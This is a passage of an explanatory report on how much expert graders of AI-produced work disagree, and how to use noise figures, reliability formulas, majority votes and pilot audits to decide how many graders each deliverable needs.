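Kappa and AC1 differ so much on the correctness and evidence questions because the scientists nearly always answered yes. Kim and colleagues treat AC1 as the main measure and call agreement on both questions almost perfect.

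The table suggests that the scientists agreed much less often when one of them judged a criticism incorrect. The 743 criticisms that went on to the second question must be the ones that both scientists considered correct. With 85.8% agreement overall, that leaves about 36 that both considered incorrect and 129 on which they disagreed. Between them, the scientists gave 201 verdicts of "incorrect", and the other scientist confirmed only 72 of those, or 36%. A similar calculation for evidence suggests that a second scientist would confirm fewer than one in five verdicts of "insufficient".

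These judgments can still show whether most of a reviewer's criticisms are sound. They are less useful for collecting and correcting an AI reviewer's mistakes, because a second scientist would dispute most of the supposed mistakes. Kim and colleagues' comparison of human and AI reviewers also depends on these judgments. The scientists judged 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, compared with 82% to 86% for the three AI reviewers. Random errors in the judgments probably don't explain this gap, since they would tend to shrink it, but a shared prejudice against AI criticisms could have widened it.

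The scientists agreed least on significance, even as measured by AC1, although that question offered three answers instead of two. Of the three questions, it is also the closest to the overall judgment of quality that GDPval's graders had to make.

Reviewers also differ in what they notice, before they grade anything. Kim and colleagues found that one human reviewer's list covered only about 26% of another's criticisms. A grader without a checklist may likewise mark down a report for a fault that a colleague never checked for. Journals often want this variety because several reviewers together find more problems, but it becomes noise when each piece of work has only one grader.

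Experts who grade with the same rubric look for the same points, even if they would have chosen different ones. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested AI systems on 615 questions from business school cases. An AI grader scored the answers against checklists drawn from the instructors' solutions. To check the method, three trained annotators each wrote their own rubric for a subset of questions, then graded the answers before seeing the automatic version. This design can detect disagreement about what a good answer should contain, which a shared rubric would hide.

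The checklists averaged about 14 criteria. If two graders agree on each criterion 95% of the time, and their disagreements are unrelated, they would fill in the whole list identically only about half the time (0.95¹⁴ = 0.49). This hardly matters if an answer earns partial credit, because one disputed criterion changes the score by about 7 percentage points. Under Patel and colleagues' stricter method, an answer must meet every criterion, so one disputed criterion can turn a pass into a fail.

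### Why the agreement figures can't be ranked

The four studies with agreement results used different tasks, scales and measures:

| Study | Graders per item | Scale | Criteria | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 3 | AI better, tie or human better | Overall ranking with written reasons | 70.8% |
| Li and colleagues | 2 of 4 | Composite score out of 5 | 21-item rubric | ICC 0.57 |
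| Yao and colleagues | 2 | 1 to 7 | List of rated items | ICC −0.15 |
| Kim and colleagues | 2 | Yes or no (for correctness) | Three defined questions | 85.8%, kappa 0.28 |

The figures in the last column use different measures, so they don't show that scientists grade more reliably than GDPval's professionals, or that those professionals grade more reliably than audiologists. The choice of measure can greatly change how reliable graders appear. On the same 882 pairs of decisions in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, committees agreed on 77% of papers, had a kappa of 0.34 and confirmed 49% of each other's acceptances.

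The insurance audit's 55% is even less comparable, because it measures the gap between two premiums, so a lower figure means better agreement. To compare two groups of graders fairly, researchers would have to give both groups the same outputs and the same scale, or at least publish the individual scores so others could calculate the same index for both.

The table also doesn't show whether rubrics help. Li and colleagues' raters had the most detailed rubric and the only ICC well above zero, but they also graded the most varied material. A direct test would randomly assign graders to score the same outputs with or without a rubric.

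### What carries over from underwriters and judges

A nurse or lawyer who grades AI work may have as much professional experience as an underwriter or judge but be new to the task, its rubric and its scale. The underwriters in the insurance audit priced similar policies every day, in dollars, and judges know what a year in prison means. A grader who has read only two outputs doesn't yet know whether a 4 out of 7 is a harsh score. Graders may therefore start with different standards and change them as they see more work, which would add to level noise and occasion noise.

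It is uncertain how much graders' unfamiliarity with AI work adds to their disagreement. Experience made little difference to how much the underwriters or the Second Circuit judges disagreed, and it helped the breast pathologists only a little. NeurIPS reviewers disagreed a great deal even though they were judging a familiar kind of work. Unfamiliarity may make grading worse, but the older audits suggest that most of the disagreement would remain without it. Evaluators could test this by giving a random half of their graders a long practice set first.

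One way to deal with unfamiliar scales is to avoid them, as GDPval does, by asking which of two deliverables is better. A grader's general severity affects both deliverables equally and drops out, but the grader's particular reactions to each one remain. In symbols, when two different people each score one deliverable, the noise in the difference between the scores has a variance of

2 × (level noise² + pattern noise²),

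and when one person judges both, it is

2 × pattern noise².

With the NeurIPS variances, the standard deviation falls 8%, from 1.74 points to 1.59. With the 1979 judges' figures, it would fall 19%, from 6.1 years to 4.9. The gain is modest in both cases because pattern noise was the larger part. Having one grader score both deliverables separately would remove severity just as well, if the analyst uses the difference between the scores.

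In Li and colleagues' data, all four raters scored the AI above the humans on average, but the gap ranged from 0.64 to 2.34 points. Comparing the two scores removes each rater's general severity, so severity doesn't explain the range. The rater with the largest gap saw only Chinese consultations, so some of the range may reflect differences in the cases or the human audiologists. The rest would be pattern noise, such as one rater caring more than another about a written plan for the patient.

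Comparisons also don't show whether either deliverable is fit to send to a client, which is why the severity ratings of GPT-5's failures were necessary. Graders may differ in how readily they declare a tie, so their personal standards can still affect the results.

How much noise matters depends on what the grades are used for. If a company uses one grader to decide whether each AI-written report can go out, errors on different reports don't cancel, just as an insurer's high and low quotes don't. A developer who wants to know how often a model's work beats a professional's across 220 tasks needs only an accurate average, in which independent errors on different tasks partly cancel. A bias that the graders share, such as a preference for neat formatting, doesn't cancel in either case.

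The older audits are a better guide to method than to how much graders will disagree. The amount of disagreement also changes as AI improves. GDPval's graders agreed most about the weakest models, so agreement may fall as models approach or pass professional quality, even if graders are just as careful. An agreement rate measured on 2025 models may therefore be too high for later ones.

STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities, covers some of the information readers need. It asks developers who use human graders to describe the graders and how they were recruited, explain how the grading worked and how the grades were combined, and report how closely the graders agreed. An agreement figure is much easier to interpret if the report also names the agreement index and shows how often graders used each score.

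## Deciding how many experts should grade each piece of work

The number of graders a project needs depends on whether it has to score one deliverable, estimate a system's average quality or compare two systems.

The examples below all use the same invented figures. Graders score deliverables out of 100, with level noise of 8 points and pattern noise (including any occasion noise) of 12 points. A deliverable's true score is the average that a very large pool of similar graders would give it, and true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across deliverables. The "error" of a result is its standard error, and about one result in three will miss the true value by more than that.

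### Scoring one deliverable

One randomly chosen grader errs by √(8² + 12²) = √208, or about 14 points. If k graders score the deliverable independently and someone averages their scores, then

standard error = √((level noise² + pattern noise²) ÷ k).

At four hours per grading, accuracy becomes expensive quickly:

| Graders | Error (points) | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4 | 4 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 8 |
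| 3 | 8.3 | 12 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 20 |
| 9 | 4.8 | 36 |

Reducing the error to 5 points takes 208 ÷ 5² = 8.3 graders, so nine in practice. Together they would spend 36 hours grading, about five times as long as a professional needs to do the average GDPval task. Few organisations would pay for that much grading of routine work, so most have to accept a larger error or reduce the noise.

Halving the noise in an average grade takes four times as many independent graders. In an interview excerpted by Conversable Economist, Kahneman said that at least four people at Google assess each job candidate independently, which cuts the standard deviation of error at least by half. Adding graders this way doesn't reduce any bias they share.

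Instead of adding graders, evaluators could correct for severity by subtracting each grader's usual harshness, but they would first have to estimate it. If the estimate were exact, only the pattern noise would remain, and six graders would be enough (144 ÷ 25 = 5.8). However, a grader's average over four shared practice deliverables still has a pattern error of 12 ÷ √4, or 6 points, which isn't much smaller than the 8 points of severity it is supposed to correct.

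### From one grader's reliability to a panel's

Published studies often give an intraclass correlation (ICC) and no noise figure in points. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, converts the reliability of one grader's score, r, into the reliability of an average of k graders:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

It is the ICC formula from earlier with the squared noise divided by k. Solving for k gives the number of graders needed for a target reliability R:

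k = R × (1 − r) ÷ (r × (1 − R)).

When audiologists scored transcripts of hearing consultations for Li and colleagues, a single rater's scores had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.57. The study averaged two raters per transcript, which raises reliability to about 0.73. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.9 would take seven raters, since (0.9 × 0.43) ÷ (0.57 × 0.1) = 6.8.

Those seven raters would be enough only for a similar mix of transcripts. Much of the 0.57 ICC came from the wide gap between the AI's consultations and the humans'. Without that gap the ICC was about 0.2, for which the formula gives 36 raters. A developer who wants to tell good consultations from slightly better ones would therefore need about five times as many raters, even if they were just as careful.

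*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior (2026)* treats a reliability of 0.80 as adequate for decisions about individuals and 0.70 as adequate for decisions about groups. One of its measures of AI behaviour, safety calibration, reached only 0.60. The paper attributes this to nearly all the models scoring close to the maximum, rather than to much disagreement among raters. Adding raters to reach 0.80 would be a poor use of money, because the scores would still show only that the models are nearly equal. When the purpose is to score one deliverable, it is safer to set a target for the error in points than a target for reliability.

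### Estimating a system's average quality

Now suppose a developer wants a system's average score and has 50 of its deliverables. The first plan is for three people to grade all 50. With n deliverables and k graders who each grade everything,

error = √(quality spread² ÷ n + level noise² ÷ k + pattern noise² ÷ (n × k)).

The second plan is for fifty people to grade one deliverable each, so that every kind of variation is divided by 50:

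error = √((quality spread² + level noise² + pattern noise²) ÷ n).

| | Three people grade all 50 | Fifty people grade one each |
|---|---|---|
| Quality spread | 15² ÷ 50 = 4.5 | 15² ÷ 50 = 4.5 |
| Level noise | 8² ÷ 3 = 21.3 | 8² ÷ 50 = 1.3 |
| Pattern noise | 12² ÷ 150 = 1.0 | 12² ÷ 50 = 2.9 |
| Sum | 26.8 | 8.7 |
| **Error (square root)** | **5.2 points** | **2.9 points** |
| Gradings | 150 | 50 |

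The second plan has slightly more than half the error of the first and uses a third as many gradings. In the first plan, if the three graders happen to be harsh, they are harsh on all 50 deliverables, and adding more deliverables wouldn't reduce that error. Their level noise alone leaves an error of 8 ÷ √3, or 4.6 points.

Recruiting and training fifty experts to grade one deliverable each may be impractical. Having ten experts grade five different deliverables each is a reasonable compromise, with an error of √(4.5 + 6.4 + 2.9), or 3.7 points.

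If a project can pay for only 60 gradings, all by different people, it gets the most accurate average from grading each deliverable once:

| Deliverables | Graders for each | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 6 | 5.1 |

That comparison assumes new deliverables are free. Professional tasks aren't, because somebody has to write and check them. If a new task costs c times as much as one grading, the best number of graders per deliverable is about

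√(c × (level noise² + pattern noise²) ÷ quality spread²).

With the invented figures, one grader is justified for a task that takes four hours to produce, the same time as one grading, and three are justified for a task that takes 40 hours. Patwardhan and colleagues used three graders for each GDPval deliverable. Each task involved about seven hours of professional work and an average of five human reviews before any grading, while a comparison took a little over an hour, so using three graders is easy to defend given the time already spent on each task.

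In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. In simulations fitted to real datasets, even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures. With a fixed budget, grading fewer items but collecting as many as 100 responses on each could give more reproducible results.

The two conclusions are compatible because the purposes differ. Homan and colleagues tested how closely a model's ratings matched people's ratings of the same item, such as whether a tweet is offensive, rather than averaging grades of a system's work. One of their main measures is the absolute gap between the model's rating and the average human rating. An absolute gap can't be negative, so errors in the human averages tend to inflate the measure instead of cancelling across items. Collecting more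 responses per item directly reduces this inflation. Someone can also rate a tweet in seconds, whereas almost no one could get a hundred expert readings of a legal memo.

### Comparing two systems

When the same graders score both systems, their severity drops out of the difference. Suppose both systems do the same 50 tasks, and the true gap between their deliverables varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the same three people grade everything, the error of the average difference is

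√(15² ÷ 50 + 2 × 12² ÷ 150) = √6.4, or 2.5 points.

If three experts grade the first system and three others grade the second, the difference in severity between the groups adds 2 × 8² ÷ 3 = 42.7 under the square root. This raises the error to 7.0 points, even though the number of gradings is the same.

This calculation assumes that a grader's reactions to different deliverables are unrelated, but they often won't be, because a system tends to write in the same style every time. A grader who dislikes bullet points may mark one system down on all 50 tasks. Suppose these lasting reactions, which are part of the 12 points of pattern noise, have a standard deviation of 4 points. The error of the difference then rises from 2.5 to 4.1 points, and three graders couldn't reduce it below 3.3 even with unlimited tasks. If fifty people each graded both systems on one task, the error would be 3.2 points,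 with a third as many gradings.

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found that the ranking of AI systems in their own benchmark depended on which raters they used. Eight systems summarised the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis, and three fluent speakers rated every summary from 1 to 5. The usual statistical test, which doesn't account for the choice of raters, found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of systems. A test that treats the three raters as a sample of possible raters found none. Leaving out one rater changed the top-ranked system in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku ranked first with one pair of raters and last with another.

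Part of the reason was that raters valued length differently. One gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji in a summary, while another showed no clear preference for longer summaries. Some systems nearly always used five emojis and others fewer than three, so the first rater consistently favored the systems that wrote longer summaries.

Calculated from the published mean squares, the standard deviation of the raters' lasting reactions to a system was about 0.26 points. With three raters, the difference between two systems would therefore have an error of about 0.2 points, no matter how many sentences the raters scored. The best and worst systems were only 0.34 points apart. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a ranking with a reliability of 0.8 would need 27 raters, and that three raters could not achieve it with any number of sentences.

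Even 27 is probably too low. The calculation appears to treat all of the spread in the eight average ratings as real, since that assumption reproduces the published figures. But the averages had a standard deviation of about 0.12 points, and the raters' disagreement alone should produce about 0.15. Subtracting that noise first would leave no real differences to measure, much like a negative ICC. Emoji ratings are unusually subjective, and personal taste may influence professionals with a rubric less, but three graders are too few to show whether it does.

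An evaluator who treats 150 grades from three people as 150 independent opinions will be overconfident in the result. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in simulations for *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled ratings of 350 AI conversations by 123 people, each of whom had rated every conversation, and compared two simulated models, one deliberately worse, using 5,000 ratings. When they ignored who had given each rating, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equal) was 0.019. When they kept each person's ratings together, it was 0.045. On a dataset of social media comments, keeping each person's ratings together raised the number of ratings needed to find a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

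### Majority votes

GDPval's graders chose between two deliverables, so a project like it would combine votes instead of averaging scores. If each grader has a probability p of picking the better deliverable, a majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

| One grader | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
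| 82% | 91% | 96% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

Adding graders helps least when two deliverables are close in quality. If each grader has an 82% chance of picking the better one, the majority of three graders will be right more than 90% of the time, but at 60% it takes about forty graders to reach that accuracy. If the deliverables are equally good, adding graders doesn't help, because there is no right answer.

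The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. The theorem assumes that one answer is correct, that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of choosing it, and that voters' errors are independent. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) explains why the last two assumptions rarely hold together. Voters who never speak to each other still share evidence, training and methods, so a misleading case will mislead many of them at once. Each voter may then be more likely to be wrong than right, in which case adding voters makes the majority less reliable.

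Suppose graders are right 90% of the time on nine comparisons out of ten, but only 10% of the time on the tenth, where a polished deliverable contains a serious mistake that is easy to miss. Each grader is then right 82% of the time on average, as in the table. But a majority of three is right 88% of the time, rather than the 91% it would reach if each grader were 82% accurate on every comparison, and no larger panel can exceed 90%. The graders would also agree with each other 82% of the time instead of 70%, so the agreement rate would make the panel look better than it is.

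Evaluators also shouldn't compare a win rate based on majority votes with one based on single votes. If each grader has a 60% chance of preferring a system on every task, that system wins 60% of tasks when one grader votes but 65% when the majority of three graders decides.

To find out which of two systems wins more often overall, votes on new tasks are usually worth more than repeated votes on the same one. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for the number of independent votes needed:

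n ≈ 2.63 ÷ δ²,

where δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%. The rule follows from the standard deviation of one vote, which is about 0.5 when the systems are close. For a 90% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, δ has to be 3.24 standard errors, and (3.24 × 0.5)² is about 2.63. A win rate of 70% takes 66 votes, 60% takes 263, and 56% takes 731. At an hour per vote, the last comparison would use 731 expert hours.

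Lee calls these figures a best case, because ties and any dependence between votes increase the number needed. GDPval, for example, used three deliverables per model for each of 220 tasks and three graders for each deliverable, or 1,980 votes per model. If those votes were independent, the smallest win rate the test could reliably detect would be about 54%. But graders who see the same deliverable agree about 71% of the time. If the model and the professional win equally often and there are no ties, the 1,980 votes are worth about 460 to 1,080 independent ones, depending on how similar the three deliverables for each task are. The smallest detectable win rate then rises to between 55% and 58%, so the test is still precise enough for many purposes.

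### Errors that extra graders do not remove

All these formulas shrink only the part of the error that differs between graders. If the graders share an error on a deliverable, then

total error = √(shared error² + (level noise² + pattern noise²) ÷ k).

Suppose confident prose leads every grader to miss the same flaws, and this shared error is typically 6 points. With nine graders, the total error would then be 7.7 points instead of 4.8, and with a hundred it would still be above 6. A noise audit measures disagreement between graders, so it can't detect an error they all share. Detecting that error requires an outside check, such as work with known mistakes or graders with a different background.

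Shared errors may badly weaken panels of AI judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked 32 language models three sets of questions about what follows from short texts. They compared the share of models choosing each answer with the share of people choosing it. On the three sets, the 32 models were about as accurate as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people, and adding more models of the same kind would raise those numbers only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. The comparison favours people, since their answers define the target. Even so, an evaluator who replaces nine experts with 32 AI graders shouldn't assume that the panel's effective size has grown.

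Discussion before scoring creates the same problem among experts, as it probably did among the NeurIPS reviewers. It also shrinks their disagreement, so the formulas would give a lower number of graders for the project. Graders should therefore submit their scores before conferring, even if the final grade comes from revised scores.

### A pilot audit for a grading project

A small noise audit at the start of the project can supply the noise figures. Published studies are a poor source because their tasks and scales differ. In the audit, several experts from the pool that will do the real grading separately score the same deliverables, using the real rubric and the usual amount of time. If the project compares systems, the set should include several deliverables from each to show whether graders consistently favor one system.

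The analysis works as it did for the federal judges. With k graders and n deliverables,

pattern noise² = interaction mean square,

level noise² = (grader mean square − interaction mean square) ÷ n, and

quality spread² = (deliverable mean square − interaction mean square) ÷ k.

The evaluators put these figures into the formula that fits their purpose and try different numbers of graders and deliverables. In generalizability theory, this second step is a decision study. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory (2025)* used one to predict how reliably essay tests would measure students. With two writing tasks and two raters, the reliability coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. Adding tasks made both human and AI scores more reliable.

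A small pilot gives only rough estimates of noise. Six people who each grade eight deliverables produce 48 gradings, which take 192 hours at four hours each. If the estimates were 8 points for level noise and 12 for pattern noise, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 4 to 22 points and 10 to 16 points, respectively. Level noise is harder to estimate because six graders provide only six levels of severity. If twelve people each graded the same four deliverables and the estimates were the same, the interval for level noise would narrow to about 4 to 16 points for the same 192 hours, but four deliverables are too few to show much about how quality varies. It is sensible to plan with the upper half of the range and recalculate as real grades come in.

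Experts can also regrade a few pieces from the pilot some weeks later. If occasion noise is large, asking the same expert to grade twice would remove some of it, but adding a second expert would remove more noise overall because differences in severity and personal taste would also partly cancel. Pilot grades can count towards the final results as long as the evaluators don't change the rubric afterwards.

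For pairwise comparisons, Lee recommends using a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the win rate, and then using that rate to calculate how many votes are needed. This is useful for spotting large differences but risky for small ones. In Lee's worked example, a pilot of 50 votes gives a win rate of 56%, which implies that 731 votes are needed. But the standard error of that win rate is 7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The number of votes needed would be only 66 if the true rate were 70%, but no number would be enough if it were 50%. Evaluators can avoid this problem by deciding in advance on the smallest difference they would act on and collecting enough votes to detect it.

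Crowdsourced research already uses pilots this way. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) asked online workers to check descriptions of what single neurons in a network respond to. It plotted expected error against cost for different numbers of raters before settling on two raters for each of 90 inputs per neuron, at about 70 cents per neuron. Expert graders cost thousands of times more per judgment, so plotting error against cost is more worthwhile for them.

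### Adding graders only where they help

Some deliverables are harder to grade than others. Suppose half have noise of 8 points and half have noise of 20. Reducing the error in the average grade to 5 points takes three graders for an easy deliverable and sixteen for a hard one. Assigning sixteen graders to every deliverable would waste thirteen gradings on each easy one, but nobody knows beforehand which ones are easy.

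A sequential design starts with a few graders and adds more depending on their answers. In the simplest version for pairwise votes, two graders vote, and a third votes only if they disagree. The result is always the same as a majority of three, because a third vote can't overturn two that match. At GDPval's agreement rate of about 71%, and ignoring ties, 100 comparisons would need about 229 votes instead of 300.

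Disagreement is harder to interpret when graders give scores. If noise follows a normal curve and is equally large on every deliverable, the gap between two scores is unrelated to the error of their average. An average of 70 is then just as likely to be far from the true score when the graders gave 55 and 85 as when both gave 70. Disagreement is a good reason to add a grader only because it suggests that the deliverable is hard. A rule that adds graders when two scores differ by more than 20 points is a useful filter, though it would catch only 48% of the hard deliverables above, along with 8% of the easy ones.

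For a pass/fail decision, the number of graders needed also depends on how far the scores are from the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and one grader's noise is 14 points. If two scores average 90, they are about three standard errors above the mark, and more grading would almost never change the decision. If they average 63, more grading could change it, even if the two scores are identical.

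*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget (2024)* tested a related method for labelling images, which collects labels until it reaches a chosen level of confidence. With the same number of labels, it labelled about 50% more images in one test and 23% more in another. The gain might be smaller for expert grading, since confidence estimates need plenty of data on each labeller and an expert may grade only a handful of deliverables. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth (2026)* reports a similar limit for rankings. Spreading comparisons over more judges improved the ranking when there were plenty of comparisons but made it worse when there were few, because the method then had too little data from each judge to summarise how that judge votes.

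Moving votes between tasks helps less. Lee shows that when all kinds of task are about equally informative, no allocation does much better than spreading votes in proportion to how common each kind is. Concentrating votes helps only if a few kinds of task account for most of the difference between the systems.

Later graders shouldn't know the earlier scores, or even that there was a disagreement, because either could change how they read the work. With normally distributed noise, averaging all the scores is more accurate than dropping the one furthest from the others. Evaluators need to set the stopping rule before grading starts. If a developer keeps adding votes until its own system is ahead, the result will exaggerate the system's quality.
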